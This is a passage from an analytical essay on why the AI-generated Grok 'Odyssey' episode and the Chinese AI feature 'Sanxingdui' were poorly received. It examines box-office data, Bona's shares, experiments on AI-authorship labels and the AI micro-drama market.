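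Some X users responded more favorably, telling the makers that the episode was a good step forward for AI video. One predicted that "there will be growth", and Franklin found others who admired how photographic it looked. This praise was for the improving technology, and none of the admirers Quiroz-Gutierrez and Franklin mention praised the story.

The words "soulless" and "slop" kept coming up in the abuse. Viewers used "soulless" in the comments, according to GamesRadar+. Journalists also used "slop", the usual insult for cheap AI-generated material, which appears in Alexander's headline and in the summary of Euronews' *'Pure garbage'* (2026). Global Times was therefore right that foreign media had called the episode slop, but presenting "soulless slop" as the critics' verdict attributes the viewers' word to reviewers.

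### How much of this was about Musk?

Some people judged the project before there was anything to watch. In July, Gizmodo predicted that the film would be "a disaster", and the art magazine Hyperallergic published a news report by Lee (2026) headlined *Tell Us, O Muse, of Elon Musk's Racist AI Version*.

The culture-war quarrel continued in October. *Elon Musk’s AI-Generated ‘Odyssey’ Is Here to Save Western Civilization* (Hawking, 2026) opens with a long joke about it. One comment quoted by Euronews called the clip a waste of time and money "like most of Musk Inc.", which is a judgement about Musk. TechRadar's *Elon Musk tried to prove Grok could beat Christopher Nolan* argued that the project's ugly origins made its failure worse. That is a reasonable moral judgement, because Musk had attacked the casting in openly racist terms, but the film's origins don't affect how easy its plot is to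 follow.

Even so, dislike of Musk probably does not explain most of the reaction. TechCrunch's reviewer plainly had no sympathy for him, and remarked that the characters all seemed to have skin colours Musk would approve of, but admitted that the pictures were better than expected. Someone who only wanted to punish Musk would have had no reason to say so, which makes the review's complaint of boredom easier to believe. The reception on X is also evidence for this, but only weakly, because Musk's enemies can vote there too. He owns the site and has many admirers on it, yet the reply with the most votes was an obscene dismissal.

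Even a friendly viewer can check some of the complaints, though not whether a film is garbage. Whatever they think of Nyong'o as Helen, anyone can see whether Penelope has the same face in two scenes or count how many characters have names.

Musk's promise of accuracy also sent reviewers looking for mistakes. Alexander counted eighteen ships where Homer gives Odysseus twelve, and objected to the Viking look of the fleet, iron shields in the Bronze Age, and a modern-looking gold earring. This scrutiny was fair, since Musk had invited it. But Caldon points out that Nolan also departs from the poem in major ways, and Nolan's film opened to excellent reviews. Such errors can refute Musk's claim of accuracy, but they don't show that the story is badly told.

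Musk's name also brought the episode far more attention. National newspapers don't normally review seven-minute videos on social media. If Wonder Studios had posted the film on its own, it would probably have received fewer bad reviews, mainly because fewer critics would have written about it.

Caldon's deepest objection is that AI-generated work can only ever be a literal version of its prompt, and so can never give people anything to interpret or argue about. That objection would apply to every AI-generated film, including ones nobody has made yet, so the *Odyssey* episode can't count as evidence for it. His list of the episode's faults, which includes incoherent geography and a complete lack of pacing, is more useful, because another film might not have them.

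### Judging a long story by its opening

Nolan's film has grossed $1.79 billion, making it the highest-grossing R-rated film of all time and the most successful of his career, according to GamesRadar+. He shot it in six countries with a cast and crew of thousands. We learn nothing about either work by comparing the film's box office with a free video on X, and almost any seven-minute video would look poor next to a production on that scale.

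A fairer comparison comes from TechCrunch's reviewer, who watched both. The reviewer stayed attentive through Nolan's nearly three-hour film, but began checking how much of the Grok episode was left before it was half over, and could hardly imagine wanting another seven minutes, let alone a whole film. This is only one viewer's reaction, and Nolan's film had famous actors to watch while the Grok episode did not. Still, it is direct evidence of whether the episode made a viewer want a second one, which is what matters most for a first episode.

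Some parts of the episode can't be judged until later ones are out. The little wooden horse presumably foreshadows the Trojan Horse, the trick Odysseus uses to get the Greeks into the city. If a later episode brings the toy back at the right moment, the scene with Penelope may look much better than it does now. Critics of *Sanxingdui* had seen the ending, so they could say that its symbols never became important, but it is too early to say that about the horse.

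A short opening also tells us more about a feature's prospects if it fails than if it succeeds. Seven excellent minutes would have proved little, since plenty of people can make a good short film but not a long one. But if Penelope's face doesn't stay consistent for seven minutes, a hundred minutes will be harder, because she will have to appear in many more shots. Some of the other faults would be easy to fix before a second episode. Characters could say each other's names, and a writer could begin where Homer begins and drop most of the voice-over.

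Musk gave himself until the end of December 2026 to deliver the full-length film. In the October announcement, Grok Imagine's account offered viewers a full breakdown of how the episode was made if they asked for one. The breakdown could reveal details that reviewers have had to guess, such as who wrote the narration, how many clips the team threw away, and whether anyone gave the model a reference picture of Penelope.

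## What do the ticket sales of Sanxingdui prove?

The *Odyssey* episode was free, so only *Sanxingdui* had to attract paying viewers. Reporters checked its running total almost daily on Maoyan and Dengta, two Chinese ticketing platforms. 王 reported that the film took 301,500 yuan on its opening day, Friday 23 October. The total was 1.152 million yuan by Sunday evening, according to 财联社's *首部AI院线电影遇冷，上映3天收获115万票房* (2026), and 1.304 million at six o'clock on Tuesday, according to 紫牛新闻. Chen gave about 1.42 million on Thursday 29 October. 经视直播's *首部AI院线电影上映9天票房仅153万* (2026) gives 1.531 million on the ninth day, Saturday 31 October.

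The final total is probably below 2 million yuan. By the ninth day the film was earning only 0.1 per cent of the country's box office. It had averaged about 60,000 yuan a day since Tuesday, and cinemas rarely keep showing films that earn so little.

*国内AI龙标电影《三星堆：未来往事》遇冷 3天票房115万* (秋白, 2026) gives a ticket price of about 30 yuan. At that price, ticket sales of 1.42 million yuan equal about 47,000 admissions, and 1.531 million yuan equals about 51,000. Bona sold roughly one ticket for every 4,000 views of the earlier short drama.

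### Empty seats

A film's share of screenings is its percentage of all cinema showings in the country. Its occupancy rate is the percentage of available seats it sells. Early on Saturday afternoon, 石 found that *Sanxingdui* had about 3 per cent of screenings and about 1 per cent of takings, so its showings were earning about a third of the average.

毕 (2026), in *首部AI院线电影票房遇冷，制片方AI业务毛利率却高达96.8%！*, reports an occupancy rate of 0.9 per cent on the Friday and 1.2 per cent on the Saturday. For Sunday, 财联社 reported 1.1 per cent and 1.1 people per showing, which implies halls of about 100 seats. At that size, the average showing on opening day sold less than one ticket. This fits the takings. 拾柒 (2026), in *首部AI院线电影票房惨败！媒体锐评：不如《牛来》*, counts more than 10,000 showings that day, and 10,000 showings averaging 0.9 tickets at 30 yuan each would take 270,000 yuan.

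Some even lower figures need more care because they may cover only part of a day's sales. The headline of 中国商报's *首部AI电影4天票房119万元！场均人次0.1人！博纳影业跌停* (2026) gives an average of 0.1 people per showing. That figure comes from midday on a Monday, when most of the day's 8,469 showings had not started and tickets for them were still on sale. Chen's 0.2 per cent on the Thursday may have the same problem.

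### How much the film had to earn

The makers of a film receive only part of what audiences pay. By midday on 25 October, Sanxingdui had grossed 914,000 yuan, of which 797,000 was to be shared out, according to Dengta's breakdown in 毕's article. The other 117,000 was probably the ticketing platforms' service fees. Of the shared amount, cinemas got 417,000, the producers' side got 314,000 (about 34 per cent of the gross), and the rest presumably went to tax and the state film fund.

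At that rate, a film that cost 10 million yuan has to gross about 29 million to recover its budget. That is 970,000 tickets at 30 yuan, or 19 times what *Sanxingdui* had sold by its ninth day. The real figure would be higher, because advertising and distribution also cost money. Still, the target was not absurd. 金融界's *2026国庆档票房11.65亿元收官，影视股普跌，博纳影业跌超4%* (2026) lists a *Peppa Pig* film that took 54 million yuan over the seven-day National Day holiday in early October, when it was only the fifth most popular film.

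The budget is uncertain. Quji, the producer, described it as *qianwan yuan ji*, literally "at the level of ten million yuan". The phrase can mean 10 million or several times as much, which may be why Chen wrote "tens of millions". The lower figure is more likely, because 秋白 uses it and Ganglani's $1.5 million is almost exactly 10 million yuan at the exchange rate implied in Chen's article.

Chen also wrote that theatrical receipts had recovered less than a tenth of the budget. Ticket sales of 1.42 million yuan would be 14 per cent of a 10 million yuan budget, so the claim is true of total sales only if the film cost more than 14.2 million. If "recovered" refers to the money that reached the producers, about 490,000 yuan, the claim is true whichever budget is correct.

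The table below applies the 34 per cent share to several budgets. The last row uses Jiang's lower estimate for the live-action version, which Bona never made.

| Budget (yuan) | Gross needed to recover it | Tickets at 30 yuan | Recovered by 31 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 29 million | 970,000 | 5.3% |
| 20 million | 58 million | 1.9 million | 2.6% |
| 30 million | 87 million | 2.9 million | 1.8% |
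| 300 million (live action) | 873 million | 29 million | not made |

荔枝新闻 concluded that cutting costs is not the same as earning income. That is true, but low costs also reduce the loss if a film fails. A live-action *Sanxingdui* would have needed twice what the most popular film of the National Day holiday earned that week, and Bona could have lost hundreds of millions of yuan if it had flopped. Bona lost perhaps 9.5 million on the AI-generated film, before any income from streaming.

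Some reports contrasted the poor sales with the 96.83 per cent gross margin that Bona declared for its AI drama business in the first half of 2026. The margin comes from 1.93 million yuan of revenue and 61,300 yuan of costs. Film companies normally record most of a film's production costs when it is released, so those accounts probably did not yet include the cost of *Sanxingdui*. If so, the margin does not show whether AI features make money.

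### Bona's shares

Investors had been far more excited than cinemagoers. Bona announced the release date on 27 September, and the next day its shares rose by 10 per cent, the exchange's daily limit. That evening the company warned in a notice that the film had not opened and that its box-office income was uncertain. According to 金融界's *博纳影业涨幅收窄至超5%，强调《三星堆：未来往事》尚未正式上映 影片票房收益存在不确定性* (2026), the shares still came close to the limit again on the 29th before giving up part of the gain. They reached the limit on 9 and 12 October, and Bona repeated its warning.

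The share price then fell 7.78 per cent over the last five trading days before the first weekend, although it rose 4.41 per cent on the day of release. On Monday 26 October, the first trading day after the weekend's takings came out, the shares fell by the daily limit to 5.54 yuan.

The timing suggests that the ticket sales contributed to the fall in Bona's shares. But 每经网's *文化传媒板块震荡走低 慈文传媒、博纳影业跌停* (2026) reported that morning that culture and media shares were falling generally, and that Ciwen Media had also fallen by the daily limit. The money lost on the film can't have been investors' main worry, because Bona had already lost 169 million yuan in the first half of the year, about 17 times the film's probable budget. Investors were more likely lowering their hopes for AI films in general. Most people who bought shares in September could not have seen the film, and the sales figures that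 led others to sell in October contain no information about its plot.

### Why did so few people come on the first day?

Almost none of the people who stayed at home on 23 October had seen the film, so the holes in its plot can't have put them off. 拾柒 mentions a few exceptions, viewers who attended previews and said they wouldn't pay to see it in a cinema. But preview audiences were too small to keep thousands of halls empty by word of mouth. Previews and advance bookings probably explain why 王 found a cumulative total of 401,000 yuan on the Saturday morning, about 100,000 more than the opening day's takings.

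The story may have kept people away on the first day, but if so, it did so through the advertising. The premise is part of the story, and anyone could learn it from a trailer. Some people had also watched the short drama and may have decided that three minutes at a time was enough. Reviewers had different complaints. They objected to the unprepared trip to Egypt and to symbols that the film never brings back, which only people who had already bought tickets could know about.

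The time of year greatly affected ticket sales. During the National Day holiday, 32 million people went to 3.29 million showings, an average of nearly ten per showing. On Saturday 24 October, *Sanxingdui* sold about 1.2 tickets per showing and earned about 36 yuan, roughly a third of the average for all films. That average was therefore about 108 yuan, or three tickets at the holiday's average price of 36.41 yuan. This estimate is rough because 石's shares come from the early afternoon and the occupancy rate from the whole day. If it is about right, the time of year explains the drop from ten people per showing to three, and something about this film explains the further drop to about one.

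Even an average of three is a hard standard for most films, because a few hits take so much of the money. The holiday's three leading films took 72 per cent of that week's ticket sales. A film that earns a third of the average per showing is doing badly, but many ordinary releases must do about as badly.

Competition from other films is a weaker explanation. Some of the holiday hits were probably still playing, but if one of them had been drawing big crowds that Saturday, the average would have been higher than three. The film was also easy to find, since it opened in 6,901 cinemas with 7,922 showings at prime time. Its tickets were cheaper than the holiday average, so the price could have put people off only if they compared it with the AI dramas they could watch for free.

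The lack of stars is a more plausible explanation. A familiar actor gives people a reason to choose a film they know nothing else about, and can promote it on television. The cast of *Sanxingdui* had no fans and couldn't give interviews. One maker of AI content told 毕 that audiences see an invented AI character as a fake person. The maker was considering connecting such characters with real people to make viewers care more.

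Bona promoted the film mainly as the first of its kind. This brought a lot of news coverage, and Bona's notice to investors mentioned the attention, so obscurity doesn't explain the takings well. But 石 argues that as AI-made work becomes more common, "made with AI" becomes a weaker reason to buy a ticket. Dislike of AI-made work may have kept other people away. It is impossible to separate these causes using the takings, because the lack of stars, the novelty campaign and the AI label were all present from the first morning.

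The first-day ticket sales were most likely due to a quiet weekend and a film that gave most people no particular reason to go out, both of which could happen even if the script wasn't bad.

### After the first weekend

The film earned about 750,000 yuan over Saturday and Sunday, more per day than on its opening Friday. It earned only about 150,000 over Monday and Tuesday, but most films lose much of their audience on a Monday.

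Comparing one Friday with the next is fairer. The total rose by about 110,000 yuan between Chen's figure on Thursday 29 October and lunchtime on Saturday 31 October, so the second Friday can't have brought in much more than that. The first Friday brought in 301,500 yuan, which means sales fell by more than 60 per cent.

Word of mouth is one possible cause of the fall in ticket sales. 经视直播 reported that many viewers had squirmed in their seats and found the film bland. Another possible cause is that cinemas had begun to withdraw it. 毕's figures show that prime-time showings dropped from 7,922 on the Friday to 2,919 on the Saturday, too soon for word of mouth to have had much effect. Cinema managers were probably reacting to empty seats. With fewer showings, the film would have sold fewer tickets even if everyone who saw it had loved it.

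The film faded faster than the platform had forecast, which gives some support to the word-of-mouth explanation. Dengta predicted a final total of 2.078 million yuan on Saturday morning and raised this to 2.505 million by Sunday, but six days later the film was still almost a million short and earning very little. Such forecasts can be badly wrong, so this is only modest evidence that audiences disliked the film more than usual.

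The decline in daily sales did not cause the commercial failure. If *Sanxingdui* had matched its first-day sales on each of its first nine days, it would have made about 2.7 million yuan, less than a tenth of the box office required to recover a 10-million-yuan budget. After that start, it could have broken even only if its audience had grown many times over.

Films do sometimes recover from a weak opening. *Tuan Yuan Ling*, the AI-made panda cartoon from February, opened with only 62,000 yuan, about a fifth of what *Sanxingdui* took on its first day, but finished with 15 million, according to 王. Perhaps families came at weekends for the pandas, or schools organised trips. The storytelling explanation is most useful here, because a film that people loved might have recovered from a bad first day, but *Sanxingdui* gave few viewers a reason to recommend it to their friends.

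### Niu Lai

*Niu Lai*, the animated film that a mother and son made by hand, had the most extreme recovery of the year. Reports disagree about its first-day takings on 5 August. 王 gives 34.2 million yuan, 深圳新闻网's *《牛来》票房逆袭破37万* (2026) gives 3,420 yuan, and OnlineKhabar's *Mocked Chinese animated film ‘Niu Lai’ becomes unexpected box office hit*, citing Global Times, gives 342 yuan.

The first figure is impossible, because 孔 (2026), in *上映10天仅7711元票房，国产动画《牛来》也“火”了*, found a total of 7,711 yuan and 278 admissions after ten days. Someone probably turned 3,420 yuan into 3,420 *wan*, a unit of ten thousand. Of the other two figures, 3,420 yuan is more likely. 3DM's *《牛来》票房突破1000万！抽象电影上演最魔幻票房逆袭* (2026) gives 7,169 yuan for the first nine days and reports that cinemas cut the film back to fewer than ten showings nationwide. If the film had opened with 342 yuan, its daily takings over the next eight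 days would have had to average more than double that while cinemas were dropping it. If it opened with 3,420 yuan, its average daily takings fell after the first day.

On 14 August, people began posting clips they had filmed off cinema screens. The poster had suggested a film like a delicate ink painting, but the clips showed a crudely modelled calf staring into the camera and subtitles with spelling mistakes. 第一财经's *票房冲上千万，反套路《牛来》成暑期档黑马* (2026) reports that many people could hardly believe this was a cinema release and wanted to check for themselves. The film went from 16 showings to 2,322. It took 876,000 yuan on 15 August and, according to 3DM, 6.28 million the next day. It ended with about 64 million, 42 times what *Sanxingdui* had made by its ninth day and enough to cover that film's budget twice.

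Some people bought tickets because the title sounds like an announcement that a bull market is on its way. Others went to laugh together. 第一财经 describes a Shanghai cinemagoer who joined a screening for 60 strangers, organised the day before. For her, the film was only the background to an event where people filmed the screen, swapped cow-themed souvenirs and stayed behind to talk.

*Niu Lai* is hard to reconcile with Feng's claim that people go to the cinema for a complete and moving story. 孔 reported that its viewers found the plot muddled and empty, and some said casually generated AI images looked better. An AI producer in 毕's article said that cinema is a market for content, not for production, and that a film with a bad script will flop. *Niu Lai* supports the first claim but contradicts the second. It took 42 times as much as *Sanxingdui* despite the complaints about its plot, which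 suggests that takings don't measure storytelling.

One freak success doesn't refute the weaker claim that most films need a good story. *Niu Lai* also came out in summer, when far more people were going to the cinema than in late October. That summer season took 12.498 billion yuan, according to 东方财富网's *透视A股影视公司三季报* (2026). Even so, the film sold almost nothing in its first nine days, before the clips spread.

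People also mocked *Sanxingdui* online, but the mockery did not sell tickets, perhaps because the film's faults were familiar. Anyone with a phone had already seen smooth AI faces and stiff AI voices for free, whereas hardly anyone had seen a film as crude as *Niu Lai* in a cinema in 2026.

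## Do people reject a film because it is labelled AI-made?

Most people who ignored *Sanxingdui* on its first day knew little about its plot, but anyone who had heard of the film probably knew that AI had made it. The *Odyssey* episode came from the account of a video generator, so its viewers also knew that it was AI-made. Some people may have avoided these works or rated them lower only because AI had made them.

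A viewer who finds a scene cold may be reacting to the scene itself or to the knowledge that no actor took part, and reviews can't show which. An experiment can separate the two. Researchers show everyone the same work, but tell one randomly chosen group that AI made it and another that a person did. They may also tell a third group nothing. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because the groups are random, they should have similar tastes, so if the first group gives clearly lower ratings than the second, the label is the likely reason. The third group helps show whether the word "AI" lowers ratings or the word "human" raises them.

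*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that most of these experiments use works from only one kind of maker, so they can measure what a label does but not whether people make better art than machines. The label is also often the only clue participants have. According to the same paper, people who look at pictures or read poems barely do better than chance at telling which ones AI made. In *Sanxingdui*, by contrast, viewers could notice the chewing jaws without a label.

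### Experiments with stories

Most of the evidence comes from writing, which is easy to produce and relabel. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran 16 experiments on poems and short pieces of prose with 27,491 people. They published their plans in advance so that they couldn't pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

Their *Online Appendix* describes the first experiment, from March 2023. The researchers had ChatGPT write six poems about impermanence, regret and memory, and 1,342 Americans each read one. Some were told that ChatGPT had written it, while the others were led to believe that a poet had. They rated the poem's quality, its creativity and their enjoyment of it from 1 to 7. Readers who knew about ChatGPT gave lower ratings on all three. In a second experiment, with 2,755 people, only the enjoyment ratings were clearly lower. In a third,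 which used stories from a newer version of ChatGPT, all three ratings were lower again.

The researchers also pooled the 16 experiments in a meta-analysis. According to *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of the research, the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2 per cent on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16. A rating of 5 would become about 4.7. The effect size (Cohen's d), which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, was 0.24. This means that a randomly chosen reader who believed the author was human would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader from the other group about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the label had no effect. The label's effect is real, but most of the disagreement between readers has other causes.

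The penalty seems to depend partly on how much work people think went into a story. In the third experiment, the AI label no longer lowered ratings once the researchers allowed for perceived effort. However, the same readers rated the story and judged the effort in one sitting, so someone who disliked a story may have assumed that it took little effort. If effort does matter, Bona could advertise the work its team did. 财经网's *场均0.3个人* (2026) reports that the team generated more than 1.2 million base images, the still pictures used as material for shots, over two years.

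Bona's other defence, that people made the creative decisions, looks less promising because Raj and colleagues found that readers also gave lower ratings to work they thought a person had written with AI's help.

*The authenticity penalty* reports no reliable pattern in the AI label's effect across human, animal, alien and robot characters, although in the fourth experiment the label did less harm to ratings of creativity and enjoyment when the characters were aliens. In 财经网's article, the commentator Gao Chengyuan suggests that filmmakers start with science fiction and animation so that audiences can get used to AI characters. Gao may be right that viewers forgive an odd face on an alien, but the experiments give little reason to think they will also forgive the label.

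*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) tested false labels as well as true ones. 556 people compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4. Some saw no labels, some saw the correct ones, and some saw them swapped. The labels moved judgements 13.7 percentage points towards whichever text people thought was human. The effect was again small, with a Cohen's h (which compares percentages instead of average ratings) of 0.28. The swapped labels show that Queneau's better writing can't be the whole reason for the preference.

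Not every experiment finds a penalty. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two stories of about 200 words with a human label, an AI label or no author line. The labels made no reliable difference to creativity, enjoyment, originality or willingness to recommend the story. This result only weakly contradicts the larger project, because an experiment with about 85 people in each group would detect an effect of 0.24 only about a third of the time. They also found that people who already liked AI were more willing to recommend the stories with an AI label, so people can react differently to the label even when its average effect is small.

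### Does the label change what people pay?

A lower rating matters to a cinema only if it reduces ticket sales. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025), 654 people began a short story and then stated how much money or work they would give to finish it, with real incentives attached to their answers. People who thought AI had written the story rated it lower, but they spent as long reading it and would give just as much to finish it. The same was true even among the 36 per cent who said they valued human writing more than AI writing.

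This is a good reason not to assume that people who rate AI-labelled work lower won't buy it. But the readers had already started the story and may have wanted to know how it ended. The label could matter more to cinemagoers, who pay before the first scene and have little else to go on.

The closest experiment to this question used film pitches. In *The reel deal?*, Crosby and McKenzie (2025) showed 500 people AI-generated film ideas and found no discernible bias against them. Each pitch had a synopsis, director, leading actors, genre, rating and running time, according to ScreenHub's *Generative AI use won’t stop films from winning an Oscar*. The researchers told half the participants that AI had generated the ideas. Both halves expected to enjoy the films about equally and were about equally likely to watch them.

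Those imaginary films still had human directors and casts, so participants could look forward to seeing an actor they liked, whatever they thought of the synopsis. *Sanxingdui* had no such actor. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people react to AI in a film's planning than to AI on the screen.

### Moving pictures and music

Experiments with finished video are less common, and the available ones don't use long stories. The research company MediaScience tested adverts on 900 Americans. TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* reports no decline on any measure under four kinds of AI label. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* reports that 63 per cent of people who saw no label enjoyed the adverts, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw an icon and about 70 per cent of those who saw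 a text label. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 180 people, so differences of seven points could easily be chance. Adverts also depend much less than dramas on viewers believing in the characters.

In a second video experiment, *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* (2026) found that an AI label made a video seem less authentic. The 617 participants watched a short explanation of the Pomodoro technique, a way of dividing work into timed sessions, with footage generated by OpenAI's video model Sora. The video wasn't meant to absorb viewers in a story, so it too is quite different from a film.

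Absorption is the most important measure for a feature film, and earlier research on reading suggests that an AI label might reduce it. Live Science's *We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled AI generated* describes a study in which readers who believed AI had written a story felt less transported by it, questioned its content more, and found more reasons to disagree with it.

Something similar happens with music. Wu and Holmes, in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* (2026), played instrumental clips and asked listeners whether they had imagined a story. Listeners had done so about 50 per cent of the time when they thought AI had composed the music and 57 per cent when they thought a person had. Whether AI or a person had actually composed it made no detectable difference. The paper's two studies had 399 American participants in total, according to Music Business Worldwide's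 *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. The drop is modest, but films also rely on the audience's imagination, and viewers who are less inclined to imagine a story may do less to fill the gaps in one.

Research on pictures has found similar results. PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep* reports that an AI label slightly lowers how much people like a work and how beautiful they find it, and has a larger negative effect on how meaningful and creative they find it.

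### What people say they would watch

Surveys suggest a much stronger dislike than the experiments do. YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025) surveyed 1,106 American adults between 2 and 5 October 2025. Asked whether an AI-generated character in a live-action film would increase or decrease their interest in watching it, 53 per cent said decrease, 6 per cent said increase and 26 per cent expected no change.

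YouGov also asked whether various uses of AI in making a film were acceptable. Three of them could describe *Sanxingdui*, at least roughly.

| Use of AI | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having AI make "all of the visuals and sound" from a script by a person | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| "Creating an entirely AI-generated movie without human actors or writers" | 18% | 63% | 19% |
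| "Replacing all actors with AI-generated characters" | 11% | 75% | 14% |

A film whose visuals are all AI-generated from a human script has no human actors. Yet three times as many people accept a film described that way as accept one described as replacing all its actors with AI. Because the first description mentions a writer who keeps a job and the second mentions actors who lose theirs, many respondents may have been answering a question about employment or fairness rather than about whether they would enjoy the film.

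Attitudes vary with age, but surveys differ on which age groups are most negative. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, 55 per cent rejected generating all the visuals and sound from a human script, compared with 33 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (July 2026) asked about interest instead and found people aged 55 and over the most negative. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 were more interested than put off. For films and television with AI-written scripts, their net interest was 58 points above that of people aged 18 to 24, so producers can't treat young people as a single audience. Luminate's *AI & Media* (2026) adds that film and television viewers are most uncomfortable when AI generates everything or replaces human performers, as it does in *Sanxingdui*.

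Evidence from China is thinner. 紫牛新闻 refers to survey data in which people accepted AI comic dramas and short dramas most readily, long series less so, and cinema films least. It doesn't name the survey or give its date, sample or questions. The article attributes the difference to short dramas being free and easy to watch in spare moments, whereas cinema films require money and a long stretch of attention. If that is right, an AI label would put more people off a cinema film than a short drama, even if they disliked AI equally in both.

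*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an older experiment that suggests another reason. People trusted Airbnb profiles less when they thought AI had written them, but only if they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. Audiences might react similarly when a cinema shows one AI film alongside several ordinary ones, although trust in an Airbnb host is not the same as interest in a film.

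吴, 汤 and 王 (2026), in *67.60%受访大学生为“好故事”买单*, give firmer figures on what young Chinese people want from films in general. China Youth Daily published the survey of 942 people, mostly students, on 7 August 2026. When asked what kind of film they liked, 67.6 per cent chose a solid script and a story that resonates, 47.4 per cent impressive sights and sounds, 14.5 per cent innovation in storytelling or form, and 10.4 per cent a favourite director or actor. If they answered honestly, "the first AI film" was a poor slogan for students, and the lack of stars mattered less than one might think. But a good story is also the respectable answer, and some of these students presumably buy tickets because of an actor they like.

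People answering these surveys had nothing at stake. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, readers who preferred human writing still paid as much for a story they thought was AI-made. Stated dislike may therefore overstate lost sales, but it could also understate them, since people who tell a pollster they wouldn't mind an AI film may never see one.

### The notice on the screen

*Sanxingdui* is labelled as AI-made both in its advertising and in the film itself. Viewers see the on-screen notice about the AI-generated images and sound after they have paid, so it may have affected how they judged the film, but it can't have kept them from buying a ticket.

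*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) cites regulations on AI labels that the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued in 2025. They may not be the reason for the notice. The Cyberspace Administration oversees the internet, while the China Film Administration licenses cinema films, and 石's report doesn't connect the notice to any particular regulation. The notice may have been a condition of the film's review, an application of the 2025 regulations or Bona's own choice.

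### How much could the label explain?

The label could plausibly explain the low first-day sales because people saw it before they saw the story. On its first Saturday, *Sanxingdui* sold about 1.2 tickets per showing, when the average film sold roughly three. For the label alone to explain that gap, it would have had to keep away 60 per cent of the people who would otherwise have come. That is not far from YouGov's 53 per cent, but YouGov measured lower interest among Americans, not attendance in China. The experiments suggest a much weaker effect.

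Even a strong dislike of AI would not explain the film's commercial failure. Suppose the label kept away three in every four potential viewers, matching the 75 per cent of Americans who object to replacing all actors. Without the label, the film would have taken about 6.1 million yuan instead of 1.53 million, still only roughly a fifth of what it needed to recover a budget of 10 million. The panda cartoon *Tuan Yuan Ling* was also advertised as AI-generated and took 15 million. Perhaps people object less when AI draws animals than when it imitates actors. In the MediaScience test, 60 per cent wanted a label when AI simulates humans, but only 41 per cent wanted one on animation.

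The hostile replies to the *Odyssey* are easier to connect with the label. An average drop of 6 per cent is too small to make a contented viewer post an obscenity, but people who reply on X are not average viewers, and those who dislike AI most have the most reason to post. The complaint that the film is "soulless" also fits the experiments, since Raj and colleagues found that the label made stories with identical wording seem less authentic and less moving. However, Musk's name was also attached to the film, and we can't tell from the replies whether people were reacting to his name or to the AI label.

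Complaints about an "AI flavour", like the one from the Beijing cinemagoer in Chen's article, are harder to interpret because they can come from the label, from visible faults or from a general dislike of the film. The subtitle of *Beauty Is Human* (2026) is "When People Love AI-Generated Art, They Think a Human Made It". If that is right, people may sometimes say a picture "looks like AI" when they mean that it is bad.

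The more specific a complaint is, the less the AI label can explain it. The label may have made viewers look for faults, as it did with the readers in Live Science's report, and less forgiving of the ones they found. But it doesn't explain why the characters in the *Odyssey* never call Penelope by name, or why a pharaoh talks like a newsreader. Someone who believed that Bona had filmed *Sanxingdui* with a real cast would still find that the symbols don't reappear when the heroes decode the message.

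## Where have AI-made stories found an audience?

AI-made stories have found an audience in China's micro-dramas, which are serials made for phones, often free, with episodes of a few minutes. According to 经济参考报's *前8个月上线微短剧43万部 AI剧占比超九成* (2026), more than 800 million people in China watch micro-dramas, and AI now produces most of the new ones. The business could not exist in its present form if viewers refused on principle to watch AI-made stories. Many of the people who ignored *Sanxingdui* in October had probably seen an AI-made drama on their phones that week.

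The industry's association and the government regulator give different figures for the AI share of micro-dramas. 石 cites the China Netcasting Services Association, which put it at over 60 per cent of those released in the second quarter of 2026. According to 中国新闻网's *微短剧二季度成绩单* (2026), the association also counted 239,000 new titles that quarter and found that the live-action share had risen to nearly 40 per cent, from about 10 per cent in the first quarter. 白's *广电总局：前8个月上线微短剧中AI剧超九成* (2026) reports that an official from the broadcasting regulator told reporters in September that 430,000 micro-dramas had come out between January and August, 13 times as many as in all of 2025, and that over 90 per cent were AI dramas.

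These figures can't both be right if they count the same things. Nearly 40 per cent of 239,000 is roughly 90,000 live-action titles in one quarter, which would be a fifth of the regulator's eight-month total. The figures seem to differ mainly on live action, because both work out at about 48,000 new AI titles a month.

### Why micro-dramas suit AI

石 writes that platforms can recover what they spend on these dramas through adverts, memberships and revenue sharing. None of these requires viewers to pay for a particular drama before seeing any of it. Someone scrolling on a phone sees the opening first, and one strange image or a tight piece of plot may be enough to make them tap. The makers then need a hook near the end of each episode, such as a threat or a revelation, to bring the viewer to the next.

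This form suits short clips. At 15 seconds per clip, a two-minute episode needs at least eight, while a 100-minute film needs at least 400. The breaks between episodes also hide some faults. If a man in a wet coat arrives at his sister's door at the end of one episode and they are quarrelling indoors at the start of the next, few viewers will remember how wet the coat was. The characters still need the same faces throughout, but the makers can skip many of the dull connecting actions that are hard to generate.

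Makers can also replace a failure quickly. 大众新闻's *“已达开团人数”！AI长片进影院，这次观众为啥买账了？* (2026) repeats figures from an interview with the company 巨日禄AI, in which a team of six went from one drama a month to five, while the cost per finished minute fell from about 1,000 yuan to 400. The company presumably has an interest in making AI production look cheap. But if the lower figure is right, a series of 60 two-minute episodes would cost 48,000 yuan, and the 10 million yuan that Bona probably spent on *Sanxingdui* would pay for 208 of them.

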